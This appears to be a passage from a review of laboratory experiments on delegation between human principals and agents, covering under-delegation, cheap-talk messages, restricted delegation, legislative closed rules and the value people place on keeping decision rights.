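Average earnings may exaggerate the loss, because the principals who chose to delegate may have understood the game better than the others. Fehr and colleagues therefore also used the principals' own estimates, given in each round, of how much effort the agent would make if they delegated and if they did not. From these, they calculated what each principal who had kept the decision could have expected to earn by delegating and then choosing her own best effort. Delegating would have raised her expected earnings in 68% of cases in HIGH and 92% in PHIGH.

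They then made the test harder by assuming that the principal would make no effort after delegating, which carries little risk and was the most common choice among principals who did delegate. Even so, 75% of the principals' choices to keep the decision in PHIGH, and 47% in HIGH, would have been mistakes by their own expectations. The evidence that principals knowingly gave up money is therefore strong in PHIGH and moderate in HIGH, but it depends on stated expectations for which subjects were not paid.

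Practice only partly corrected underdelegation. From the first five rounds to the last five, delegation rose from 33.5% to 37.5% in HIGH, which could be chance, and from 36.7% to 48.7% in PHIGH, a significant increase. A principal who never delegated could not see how hard an agent with authority would work, and ten rounds may have been too few for her to try delegating.

Fehr and colleagues then had 64 other subjects play a version of PHIGH for 50 rounds. They raised the predicted gain from delegation to 17% (31 points against 26.5) and simplified the game by making the subordinate's recommendation automatic. Delegation rose during the first half and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% over the last 25 rounds. By then, most principals either usually kept control, delegating in only 11% of rounds, or usually delegated, keeping control in 12.5%. Nearly half never changed their choice after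 round 25. Inexperience evidently explains some of the early under-delegation, but not what remained in the later rounds.

### The effect of being overruled

Fehr and colleagues attribute much of the remaining reluctance to a dislike of being overruled. A principal who has delegated gets the same payment from the agent's favourite card whether or not she knows where her own favourite is. If she cares only about money, the two outcomes should affect her next choice in the same way. But principals who knew which card they wanted and saw the agent choose another were much less likely to delegate again than those who didn't know. They were about as likely to delegate again as principals in pairs where neither player had learned anything and both had received only 10 points. After the 50-round game, principals rated getting the agent's card at an average of 5.97 on a seven-point scale when they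 were uninformed, and 4.59 when they were informed.

The proposed reason is regret. A principal who finds her favourite card after delegating knows she could have had it by keeping the decision. To test this, Fehr and colleagues designed a treatment in which the subordinate could neither search nor recommend, so a principal who delegated never learned what she had missed. Principals in this treatment delegated 67% of the time over 25 rounds, compared with 41% in a treatment with ordinary subordinates and a similar predicted gain.

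Only 14 principals played the first of these treatments and 16 played the second. The treatments also differed in more than the possibility of regret, because a principal who could not search after delegating had one fewer choice to think about, which may have made delegation easier to evaluate. Principals still chose not to delegate about a third of the time when nobody could overrule them. Fehr and colleagues suggest that some people may simply prefer to be in charge.

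Under-delegation is thus well established, at least in this game, when the agent has to work for information. Principals delegated less than equilibrium predicts, less than their actual earnings justified and, especially in PHIGH, less than their own expectations justified. The size of the effect is specific to this design. Every principal began with the decision right, and the only option known to both players was a poor one, so having at least one informed player mattered a great deal.

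### Choosing a delegate on the strength of his claims

A principal may also have to decide whom to trust with a task, knowing only what the candidates claim about themselves. In Zhang and Bayer (2022), *Delegation based on cheap talk*, about 340 subjects in Adelaide, mostly students, spent seven minutes adding sets of five two-digit numbers. The experimenters then put them in groups of one principal and two applicants. The principal knew her own score but not theirs. Each applicant could send her a message about his score, but she could not check whether it was true. She then either kept her own result or replaced it with the score that one of the applicants would get when everyone did the task again.

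If the principal chose an applicant, he received a bonus of 4 Australian dollars out of her earnings. She gained only if his new score was more than four sums higher than her old one. Subjects were paid for each correct sum in the second round in any case, so a chosen applicant had no reason to slack.

Every applicant who entered wanted the bonus, whatever his ability, so in equilibrium the messages are babbling and carry no information about ability. The principal should decide by comparing her own score with what she expects of an average applicant.

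The applicants' messages were still informative. In one treatment, applicants had to state an exact score, and almost half told the truth. The others mostly exaggerated by a modest amount, so the ranking of the claims was close to the ranking of the true scores (a correlation of 0.82). Yet principals in this treatment showed no clear sign of using the claims. They relied on how they rated themselves against other people, and delegated more often when that rating was low.

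In a second treatment, applicants named a range four sums wide instead of an exact score. These messages contained about as much information, but principals made better use of them. If both applicants claimed a range high enough to make delegation profitable, the principal was 47 percentage points more likely to delegate than if neither did. In a third treatment, applicants wrote freely, and a single promising claim raised the likelihood by 68 points. Principals also learned from the style of these messages. No principal chose any of the eleven applicants who wrote something irrelevant. Those applicants had scored 9.5 on average, compared with 13.5 for the rest.

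The contrast between exact scores and ranges is less certain than it looks, because each person played only once and each of these treatments had just 39 principals. With exact scores, two promising claims raised the estimated likelihood of delegation by 24 percentage points, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than the effect with ranges.

Principals delegated in 28% of groups with exact scores, 28% with ranges and 37% with free text. Zhang and Bayer had set the bonus so that about half of the principals would gain from delegating if they knew everyone's performance. Principals did not know this and in equilibrium could not learn it from the messages, so the shortfall from one half is not under-delegation in the sense of the other experiments. Applicants and principals both averaged about 16 correct sums the second time, so a principal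 who ignored the messages should have delegated only if her own first score was below about 12. The average first score was 13, so somewhat fewer than half of the principals should be expected to delegate in equilibrium.

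## How do principals limit an agent's options as the bias grows?

In most delegation experiments, the principal must hand over the whole decision or none of it. Outside the laboratory, she can often delegate but rule out some options. In theory, she should set tighter limits as the agent's bias grows. Laboratory principals do this, and they delegate much less when they cannot set limits.

Most of the evidence comes from Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment with 466 subjects at the University of Amsterdam. A principal and an agent (called manager and worker in the instructions) face three projects and four possible states. Only the agent sees the state. Each cell of the payoff table lists the principal's payoff first and the agent's second.

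| State | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In the first three states, both players want the same project. In the conflict state, the principal wants A, the agent wants C, and B is a compromise. The players' interests agree with probability q, and each group of subjects played with a q of 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4. A lower q means a larger bias in the sense that conflicts are more frequent, though equally severe.

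Subjects kept their roles and changed partners at random. For 20 rounds, the principal had to delegate but could rule out projects beforehand. For another 20, she had to decide herself after hearing a message from the agent. In the final 20 rounds, she first chose between these two arrangements.

### What each limit is worth

At q = 0.6, each of the three agreement states has a probability of 0.2 and the conflict state has a probability of 0.4. If the agent always takes the permitted project that pays him best, the principal can expect:

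- all three projects allowed: 0.2 × (80 + 100 + 100) + 0.4 × 10 = 60
- only A and B allowed: 0.2 × (80 + 100 + 10) + 0.4 × 80 = 70
- only A allowed: 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 120 = 64

If the principal excludes C, the project the agent wants in the conflict state, she loses 90 points in state 3 but gains 70 in the conflict state, which is twice as likely. Excluding B as well gains her another 40 points in the conflict state, but this no longer makes up for her losses in states 2 and 3. If she allows only A, she isn't really delegating, because she could choose A herself without asking anyone.

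The same calculation gives a different answer at each level of agreement.

| Agreement q | All three allowed | A and B allowed | Only A allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | **72.5** | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.6 | 60.0 | **70.0** | 64.0 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 73.3 | **82.7** |

The principal should allow every option when q is above 0.70, exclude C when q is between about 0.52 and 0.70, and allow only A when q is lower.

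### The limits that principals set

The table shows what principals did in the last ten of the 20 rounds in which they had to delegate.

| Agreement q | Allowed all three | Allowed two | Allowed one | Average number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 64% | 23% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 13% | 45% | 42% | 1.7 |

Principals set tighter limits as conflict became more likely. At the two higher levels of q, their most common choice was also the best one. When they allowed two projects, they almost always chose A and B.

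Principals clearly permitted fewer projects on average at q = 0.6 than at q = 0.75, but the evidence for a further fall at q = 0.4 is weaker. The average fell from 1.9 to 1.7 between q = 0.6 and q = 0.4, which could be due to chance, although the mix of limits did change significantly. The two comparisons come from separate waves of data collected by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, the first in 2014, and only the groups with q = 0.6 appear in both.

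At q = 0.4, many principals allowed too many projects. A principal earns about 39 points a round less by allowing all three projects than by insisting on A, and about 9 points less by allowing A and B. At the frequencies in the table, these two choices would lower average earnings by about 9 points. Principals actually earned 9.5 points less than they would have by always choosing A.

Principals who later chose to delegate made the worst of these mistakes less often. At q = 0.4, only 1% of them allowed all three projects. They had more experience by then, and those who found delegation unprofitable could avoid it.

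### Do limits provoke retaliation?

An agent who resents a limit may retaliate against the principal. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) called such reactions the hidden costs of control, and found them in an experiment in which the agent had no private information. If agents with private information react the same way, a limit that is profitable in theory may not be worth imposing.

In the Amsterdam game, the agent has the clearest opportunity for revenge in state 3 when the principal has excluded C. He can still choose B, which gives each player 10 points, 90 fewer than C would have, or he can choose A out of spite, which gives both nothing. Agents chose A in only 3% of these cases at q = 0.4 and up to 10% at q = 0.75.

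Even if every agent had taken this opportunity to retaliate, the best limit would hardly have changed. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016), an earlier version of the study covering the first 230 subjects, calculates that full delegation would become best at about q = 0.68 instead of q = 0.70. At q = 0.6, allowing A and B would still be worth 68 points.

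The game is therefore a mild test of the objection. An agent who takes revenge loses as many points as the principal does, and in state 3 neither has more than 10 points left to lose. Employees who can quietly work less hard can hurt an employer with less harm to themselves, and the experiment does not measure this.

Limits could also lower the principal's expected points if agents would have shown restraint when given a free choice. In the conflict state, agents with a free choice took the compromise B instead of C in 13% of cases at q = 0.75, 24% at q = 0.6 and 22% at q = 0.4. At q = 0.6, this restraint raises the value of full delegation from 60 points to about 67, which is still less than the 70 the principal can expect by excluding C. About 36% of agents would have to choose B in the conflict state for full delegation to match excluding C.

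### What agents reveal when the principal decides

When the principal kept the decision, the agent could make a factual statement, such as "The state is 3", or a recommendation, such as "I recommend project C". He could also decline to do either. The next table lists each statement with the matching recommendation.

| Agreement q | True message in states 1 to 3 | Conflict state: points to state 2 or project B | Conflict state: points to state 3 or project C | Conflict state: open |
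|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93–99% | 43% | 54% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 92–99% | 61% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 94–98% | 62% | 26% | 12% |

The last column counts agents who admitted that the state was 4 or declined to say anything useful, which the principal could take as a hint of conflict. Agents were almost completely honest when it benefited them but otherwise rarely open.

An agent can hide a conflict by claiming that the state is either 3 or 2. If he claims 3, the principal may choose C, which gives him 120 points, or she may suspect him and choose A, which gives him 10. If he claims 2, she will probably choose B, which gives him 80.

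Some agents may have been reluctant to state a falsehood. In the second wave, agents could only make factual statements in some sessions and only recommendations in others, though they could always decline to make one. At q = 0.6, agents sent what Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof count as a truthful message in 15.7% of conflict states when limited to factual statements and 2.5% when limited to recommendations. At q = 0.4, the figures were 16.7% and 7.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

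The messages available to agents may explain part of this gap. An agent restricted to facts could say "The state is 4", and most of the truthful messages at q = 0.6 were of this kind. An agent restricted to recommendations could be open only by declining to recommend anything, or by recommending A against his own interest, which nobody did.

Agents in the first wave, who could send either factual statements or recommendations, were open in 4.5% of conflict states at q = 0.6. Few agents switched to recommendations in conflict states, although a person who wants to mislead without telling an outright lie should prefer them there. At q = 0.6, agents made factual statements in 80% of agreement states and 73% of conflict states, and most of those made in conflict states were false.

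Principals in the first wave trusted factual statements more than recommendations. At q = 0.75, they chose C after 54% of claims that the state was 3, but after only 22% of recommendations to choose C. The average message frequencies suggest that this distrust of recommendations was misplaced. C is the better choice whenever the probability of state 3 is above 52%. About 62% of the claims were true, and about 68% of the recommendations came from agents who were in state 3.

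### How unpredictable principals keep agents informative

The pattern of messages resembles a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, in which players choose at random between some of their options, with fixed probabilities. In this equilibrium, the agent tells the truth in states 1, 2 and 3. In the conflict state, he sometimes reports state 2 and sometimes state 3. The principal believes the messages "1" and "2", but when she hears "3" she sometimes chooses C and sometimes A.

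Each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent. In the conflict state, the claim "2" earns the agent a certain 80 points. If the principal chooses C with probability c after "3", that claim is worth the same to him when

120c + 10(1 − c) = 80

which gives c = 7/11, or about 64%.

The principal must also be indifferent between A and C. Let p be the probability that an agent who says "3" is telling the truth. Then A is worth 120(1 − p) to her and C is worth 100p + 10(1 − p). These are equal when p = 11/21. At q = 0.6, this requires the agent to say "3" in 5/11 of conflict states and "2" in the other 6/11.

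At q = 0.6, this equilibrium gives the principal 75.3 points a round, more than the 70 she can get from the best limit. A limit either bans C, which loses its benefit in state 3, or permits it, which lets the agent take it in every conflict. A principal who accepts C only some of the time gets part of that benefit and still leads many agents to settle for the compromise in a conflict. Delegation cannot reproduce this, because an agent who knows the state and makes the decision has no reason to choose at random.

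The principal could do better still if she could commit to a lottery in advance. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof worked out the best such rule in 2016. At q = 0.6, she would promise A in state 1, B in states 2 and 4, and a lottery in state 3 with a 7/11 chance of C and a 4/11 chance of A. An agent in the conflict state would gain nothing by claiming state 3, and the principal would earn about 81 points. In Crawford and Sobel's uniform game, however, a lottery cannot improve on a simple cap.

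At q = 0.75 and q = 0.6, the game also has an equilibrium without randomness, in which the principal learns only whether the state is 1 and chooses B if it is not. This gives her 67.5 points at q = 0.75 and 70 at q = 0.6. Agents revealed considerably more than they would in this equilibrium, but no more than the mixed equilibrium allows, so the experiment does not show overcommunication at these two levels.

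The results match the theory's predictions broadly but not in detail. In the conflict state, the theory predicted that agents would claim state 3 in 91% of cases at q = 0.75 and 45% at q = 0.6, but they did so in 54% and 31%. It predicted that principals would answer "3" with C in 64% of cases at both levels, but they did so in 50% and 35%. Still, among agents who met the conflict state more than once, about 35% varied their messages at q = 0.75 and about 60% did at q = 0.6.

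### A few believers can keep the language honest

At q = 0.4, the mixed equilibrium does not exist because conflict is so common that the principal would choose A even after hearing "2". In the predicted outcome, she always chooses A and learns nothing from the messages. But agents kept telling the truth in states 1, 2 and 3, so they did overcommunicate at this level.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof propose that a minority of credulous principals may be enough to explain this. Suppose nearly all principals choose A whatever they hear. An agent in state 2 gets nothing from A. If one principal in twenty would believe him, saying "2" earns him 5 points on average, and a false message earns him less. In state 3 he might instead get 10 points from project B, so honesty is certain to earn him more only if more than one principal in ten is credulous.

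The agent does not know which kind of principal he faces, so he is honest with all of them in states where agent and principal agree. This makes his messages more informative for sceptical principals too, and they sometimes believe "2" as a result, which gives agents a further reason to keep using it truthfully. A small number of believers can therefore change the behavior of many people who are not credulous.

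In the equilibrium with credulous principals at q = 0.4, sceptics always answer "3" with A, so only credulous principals choose C. Real principals chose C after 23% of "3" messages, which would imply that 23% were credulous. With that share, principals should have chosen B after about 36% of messages pointing to state 2, but they did so after 61%. Matching that figure would require about 39% of principals to be credulous. No single share fits both responses, so the model is better at explaining why honest talk survives than how principals responded to it.

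Direct measurements of credulity give little support to credulity as an explanation. At the end of each session, former agents learned a number from 1 to 6 and reported it to former principals, earning more the higher the number they reported. The former principals could follow the report, which earned them 500 points if it was true and nothing if it was false, or take a safe 150. Of the former principals, 47% followed every possible report, and 34% of the former agents were always truthful. But following a report earns at least as much on average as the safe option whenever the report is at least 30% likely to be true, so following was not always naive.

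Both measures were only weakly correlated with how the same people had behaved earlier. The correlation was 0.10 between exaggerating the number and lying in the conflict state, which could be chance, and 0.11 between following reports and following the agent's messages. Many people who refused to lie in the number game had evidently been willing to hide a conflict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that people may find it easier to tell an occasional lie in a relationship where honesty is usually in their interest.

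Level-k reasoning does not fit perfectly either. Starting from an honest agent, three steps of reasoning would lead an agent in state 3 to expect not to be believed, and so to claim state 2 to secure at least project B. Agents in state 3 hardly ever did this.

### When listening lowers the principal's payoff

Principals do not necessarily make better decisions when agents report honestly in most states. The table compares what principals earned under each arrangement with what they could have expected to earn by choosing A in every round.

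| Agreement q | Expected from always choosing A | Gain from deciding after a message | Gain from delegating with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50.0 | +23.0 | +21.2 |
| 0.6 | 64.0 | +9.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.4 | 82.7 | −3.5 | −9.5 |

At q = 0.4, principals would have been better off ignoring their agents. The messages were still strongly related to the state, but on average not strongly enough to justify choosing a project other than A. The average message frequencies imply that about 74% of messages pointing to state 2 came from agents in the conflict state. After such a message, A was worth about 89 points and B about 85. After a message pointing to state 3, A was worth about 67 points and C about 50.

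On average, then, A was the best reply to every message. Yet principals chose B after 61% of the messages pointing to state 2, and B or C after 40% of those pointing to state 3. Such departures from A are enough to account for the loss. In about two-fifths of the groups, agents were honest enough for B to be the better reply to "2", and in about a sixth, C was the better reply to "3", but a principal who saw only her own rounds could not easily tell whether she was in one of these groups. Receivers in Cai and Wang's game lost money in a similar way when the bias was 4.

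### Limits make principals more willing to delegate

When principals could choose between delegation and cheap talk, they delegated in 37% of rounds at q = 0.75, 35% at q = 0.6 and 29% at q = 0.4. Chance could explain this decline. Theory does not clearly predict these rates, because the best limit on the agent's options and the best cheap-talk equilibrium are worth similar amounts, and which is better depends on the equilibrium the players reach. Principals adjusted to conflict mainly by changing what they allowed the agent to do, and much less by changing whether they delegated.

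In the last ten rounds of the second wave, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof removed the option of setting limits, so a principal had to either allow all three projects or decide herself. Delegation fell from 35% to 15% at q = 0.6 and from 29% to 6% at q = 0.4. Both falls are statistically significant.

Principals are unlikely to have simply lost interest in delegation by the rounds without limits, which always came last. In the first wave, where principals could set limits in all 20 rounds, they delegated in 40% of rounds at q = 0.75 and 36% at q = 0.6, about the same as in the first ten.

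The principals who refused to delegate without limits were also right, so the low rate of full delegation does not mean they under-delegated. If the agent is selfish, full delegation at q = 0.6 is worth 60 points, less than the 64 a principal can expect from choosing A without consulting anyone. At q = 0.4, the values are 43 and 83 points.

Most principals kept the decision themselves even when they could limit the agent's options. They earned significantly more by deciding after a message than by delegating at q = 0.6, and about as much at the other two levels of q. Principals who had earned more from delegating in earlier rounds delegated more often later.

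Principals' inability to limit the agent's options may also have affected earlier results. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out that in the game where Lai and Lim's principals almost always kept authority, a principal who could have banned one action would have done as well by delegating as by keeping it, though nobody knows how many would have delegated.

### Limits on the decision-maker instead of the agent

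A principal can also give an agent power by limiting her own options. Some legislatures do this by considering a committee's bill under a *closed rule*. This amounts to delegation with a veto, because the legislature may accept the bill or keep the existing law (the status quo) but may not amend the bill. Under an *open rule*, the legislature can hear the committee's advice and then pass whatever it likes.

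Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested both rules on 350 students in Hong Kong. (The figures below are from this working paper, whose journal version appeared in 2019.) The state was a number from 0 to 100. Two committees knew it, but the legislature did not. One committee had a bias of 10 or 20, meaning it wanted an action that far above the state, and the other wanted an action the same distance below it. Under the closed rule, the legislature had to choose between the first committee's proposal and a status quo of 50, after hearing from the second committee.

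The veto matters most when the state is near the status quo of 50. If the first committee proposes what it wants, the proposal misses the state by the full bias. The legislature therefore does better with the status quo whenever the state is within that distance of 50. That range is 40 to 60 at a bias of 10 and 30 to 70 at a bias of 20. Subjects behaved much like this, mostly keeping the status quo for states from 40 to 60 at the smaller bias and from 30 to 75 at the larger one, and usually accepting proposals in more extreme states.

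Battaglini and colleagues split the legislature's loss, the squared distance between action and state, into the part that comes from a systematic shift in the committee's favour and the part that comes from the remaining variation around that shift. A legislature that always chose 50 would lose about 833.

| Bias | Rule | Loss from shift | Loss from variation | Total loss | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
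| 10 | Closed, two committees | 27.8 | 47.2 | 75.0 | 73 |
| 10 | Open, two committees | 1.1 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 53 |
| 10 | Open, one committee | 9.5 | 124.6 | 134.1 | 308 |
| 20 | Closed, two committees | 55.1 | 296.1 | 351.2 | 187 |
| 20 | Open, two committees | 6.6 | 300.8 | 307.4 | 427 |
| 20 | Open, one committee | 5.7 | 377.4 | 383.1 | 608 |

The predictions for two committees come from an equilibrium described in 1989 by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, who first proposed the informational theory of committees. For one committee, the prediction is the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. (A later analysis by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found another equilibrium, in which two committees under the open rule reveal everything, but the subjects did not come close to it.)

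Under the closed rule, the first committee used its power to shift decisions in its own favour significantly more than under the open rule at both levels of bias. But the legislature's decisions also followed the state more closely than under the open rule when the bias was 10. This gain practically disappeared at a bias of 20.

Overall, the legislature did not do significantly better under either rule. The closed rule had the smaller total loss at a bias of 10 and the larger one at a bias of 20, the reverse of Gilligan and Krehbiel's ranking in both cases. The experiment had only four independent groups of subjects for each combination of rule and bias, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

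A second committee also helped less than theory predicts. A single committee revealed much more than equilibrium predicts, which left less for the second to add. When two committees contradicted each other, many legislatures ignored both and chose a number close to 50, which Battaglini and colleagues call the confusion effect. At a bias of 20, this happened in 31% of rounds when the state was between 40 and 60. Under the closed rule, legislatures also kept the status quo in some states where they should have accepted a proposal.

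The legislatures in this experiment did not choose their own rules, so the results show how a veto affects decisions but not when a principal would want one. Delegation theory offers a simpler limit for comparison, a cap on what a single committee may choose. The best cap is 90 at a bias of 10 and 80 at a bias of 20. If the committee always chose the permitted action it liked best, the legislature's losses would be 87 and 293, respectively. The closed rule did slightly better than this at a bias of 10 but worse at a bias of 20, even though the legislature had a second committee to warn it.

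## Is keeping authority a mistake, or something people value?

Principals may have a good reason to keep decisions that, in theory, they should delegate. If agents reveal more than they would in equilibrium, asking for advice is worth more than the theory assumes. Principals may also enjoy deciding and accept lower earnings for it, or they may overrate their own judgement or the agent's advice. Experimenters have found some support for each explanation, but the extra information in agents' advice justifies less of the under-delegation than it might seem to.

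### Would delegating have paid better than listening?

Cai and Wang did not let anyone delegate, but their payoff formula is enough to calculate what receivers would have earned by doing so. Suppose that a sender who is given the decision always takes the action that pays him best. At a bias of d = 2, he wants the state plus 2. In states 1, 3, 5 and 7 he can have it, and the receiver, who ends up 2 away from her own ideal, earns 83.61 points. In state 9 he would like 11, but the highest action is 9, so she earns the full 110. Her average is

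(4 × 83.61 + 110)/5 = 88.9

The table compares the same calculation for every bias with what the subjects really earned. The delegation columns are arithmetic, not experimental results.

| Bias d | Receiver: earned with talk | Receiver: if she delegated | Sender: earned with talk | Sender: if he decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101.8 | 102.0 to 110.0 | 99.1 | 106.2 |
| 1.2 | 93.5 | 102.0 | 88.8 | 106.6 |
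| 2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 36.9 | 90.8 |

(At d = 0.5 the sender is equally happy with the exact state and the next number up, so the receiver's result depends on how he breaks the tie.)

Receivers would have earned about 8.5 points more by delegating than by relying on talk at d = 1.2, and about 5 points more at d = 2. Senders revealed more information than in the equilibrium benchmark at both levels, but receivers did not earn more as a result, so this overcommunication gave them no reason to keep the decision.

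The result at d = 2 is less secure than the one at d = 1.2 because it depends entirely on state 9, where the end of the scale stops the sender from going too high. In the other four states, delegation pays 83.6 points, almost exactly what receivers earned on average with talk. A receiver who was better than average at interpreting messages might have earned as much without delegating.

At a bias of d = 4, receivers were right to keep the decision, because full delegation would have earned them less than talk. But they would have done better to ignore the advice and always choose 5, which earns 71.6 points. Limited delegation would have been better still. If the sender could choose any action up to 6, the receiver would earn 73.4 points on average.

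Minozzi and Woon's 2018 experiment, in which senders could say only "High" or "Low", gives the same ranking. A sender who decides for himself misses the receiver's ideal by at most his bias. At a bias of 30, that is closer than receivers got with talk, whether or not they planned in advance. At a bias of 60, the sender would miss by at least 51 on average, even if he could not choose an action above 100. Receivers got closer than that with talk, so they did better by keeping the decision.

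Under the equilibrium benchmark, principals in both games also do better by delegating at moderate biases and by keeping the decision at the largest bias. The extra information changed how much a principal would gain or lose by delegating, but not which choice was better.

In some of the Amsterdam sessions, agents' advice was good enough to justify principals keeping the decision. But that game already had an equilibrium in which communication was better for principals than delegation, so keeping the decision could be right even if agents were not unusually honest.

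Some principals might also refuse to delegate out of envy. In the table, at d = 2, a receiver who keeps the decision earns more than the sender. Delegating would earn the receiver 5 more points but leave him with much less than the sender. Envy does not explain the refusals in Fehr and colleagues' card game, however, because principals who delegated in the most favourable treatment earned much more than their agents.

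### Putting a price on the decision right

A principal may refuse to delegate because she wants to avoid risk, expects little of her agent or enjoys control, and an observer cannot tell which from her refusal alone. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised a method to separate enjoyment of control from the other two motives. They wanted to measure the *intrinsic value of a decision right*, the amount a person will pay to keep a decision beyond what keeping it earns her.

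In the first part of the experiment, whoever holds the decision right chooses a project and a level of effort, which sets the probability that the project succeeds. The principal states the project and effort she will choose if she keeps the decision right. She also states the minimum effort from the agent at which she would delegate to him. The agent chooses his effort without seeing this minimum, so she cannot use it to make him work harder. She does best by naming the effort at which she is indifferent between deciding and delegating.

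At that point each arrangement amounts to a lottery with known chances of known payments. In the second part, she sees the two lotteries again, but now nobody makes a decision and a random draw settles the result. She states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each. If she cares only about the payments, she should value both lotteries equally, because she has already treated the two arrangements as equally good.

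Suppose, using invented numbers, that a principal has a 60% chance of winning 100 points if she decides for herself. If she delegates, she wins 90 points when the agent succeeds, and she will delegate only if his chance of success is at least 80%. Deciding for herself is then worth 60 points on average, and delegating at that minimum is worth 72. If she is indifferent to risk, she will ask for 60 and 72 points for these two lotteries in the second part. But she treated them as equal in the first part, so deciding for herself must have been worth an extra 12 points to her.

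The method rules out most other explanations. The principal's opinion of the agent does not matter, because she names a minimum he has to meet. Her attitude to risk affects how she values the lotteries, but it should do so in both parts of the experiment.

Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of subjects valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. On average, subjects valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more highly than the lottery they faced when they kept control. This intrinsic value was greater when more money was at stake and when the interests of principal and agent were closer.

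The last result is awkward for delegation theory because, in Dessein's model, delegation is attractive when interests are close. People may therefore most want to keep control when giving it up would benefit them. The result also suggests that subjects were not just protecting themselves from a hostile agent, since they would then have valued the right to decide most when interests clashed.

Part of the measured value of the decision right may be a reluctance to give up a possession, because every principal held the right at the start. People often ask more for something they already own than they would pay to acquire it, so an agent who had to buy the same right might offer less for it.

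### Betting on oneself

People also pay for control when nobody has authority over anybody else. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had subjects choose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Based on how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, subjects would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average subject gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from these bets.

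An earlier version of the paper, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the design. Students at the University of Delaware first had 15 seconds to look at each of twenty logic questions, ten from their own quiz and ten from their partner's. After each question, they estimated the probability of a correct answer. They then made ten choices between two bets, each worth $20 if the answer was right. For each choice, they saw their two estimates but not the questions. They took the quiz after making all ten choices.

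The payment rule gave subjects a reason to estimate their chances of answering correctly as honestly as they could. For each subject paid for this part, the computer picked one question and drew a random probability. If her estimate for that question was higher than the draw, she was paid if her answer was correct. Otherwise she got a lottery with the drawn probability of winning. Overstating her chances could therefore leave her relying on her answer when the lottery was the better bet, and understating them could leave her with the lottery when her answer was the better bet.

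Each question was equally likely to appear on either side of a choice, so people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. The roughly 84 subjects who made both estimates and choices bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. Their own estimates justified doing so 56.3% of the time. Overconfidence accounted for about two-thirds of the excess over 50%, and Owens and colleagues attribute the remaining third to a preference for control.

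The preference affected choices mainly when little money was at stake. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, subjects bet on themselves in 65.8% of cases, although their estimates justified doing so in only 53.8%. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. Of the 83 subjects who could keep control at a cost, 26 did so at least once. Fifteen subjects bet on the partner although they thought their own chances were better.

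The choices of 69 of the 84 subjects fitted a rule of the form "bet on myself unless my partner's chance is better by more than a fixed amount". On the most cautious estimate, this amount was zero for 45 people, positive for 18, who wanted control, and negative for 6, who preferred to avoid it. The positive average premium for control therefore came from a minority of subjects. It was $0.62 per choice, or $1.19 on a less cautious estimate.

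These figures may be too low, for two reasons. Someone who would rather depend on her own answer than on a random draw has a reason to exaggerate her chances in the first part, and her later bets will then look like overconfidence instead of a taste for control. Seeing the two probabilities on the screen may also embarrass people into choosing the bet with the higher one. Owens and colleagues tested the second possibility with 22 other subjects, who saw the actual questions and gave no estimates. These subjects bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. If their beliefs resembled those of the other subjects, control explained 58% of the excess of self-bets over one half, instead of about a third.

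A subject might also bet on herself because she knows little about her partner. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some subjects how their partners had rated their own chances. Others also learned the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how often previous subjects had answered the question correctly. For subjects with all this information, the gap between actual bets and those justified by the estimates was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for subjects who knew only the question.

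Owens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ignorance of the partner does not explain the premium. They point out that a few people in the best-informed group repeatedly bet on the partner against their own estimates, and that the average personal premium in that group was, if anything, higher, but this average comes from only 20 people. The experiment is good evidence that people value control in general, and weaker evidence that they still do when they know their partner well.

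### What people like about being in charge

The subjects in this quiz had no power over anyone else and no conflict of interest with their partner. They preferred to depend on themselves. A principal who keeps a decision may share this preference, but she may also enjoy power over the agent or dislike him interfering with her earnings.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, isolated the enjoyment of power. In their Power Game, a substantial fraction of people accepted a lower payment in return for the right to determine what another player earned, with no benefit to themselves. Pikulina and Tergiman report that neither concern for the other player nor confusion explains the choice. The published version, *Preferences for power* (2020), reports that people valued power more when they determined the other person's earnings directly, and that how much they valued it also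 depended on how much discretion they had.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) found a different motive, which *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* summarises as a dislike of having other people affect one's payoffs. *Don't patronize me!* adds another motive, the wish to be the author of a solution. In one treatment, about 14% of subjects resisted help even though the would-be helper could not see them do it, so they could not have been resisting to send him a message. This share was significantly higher than the rate of mistakes.

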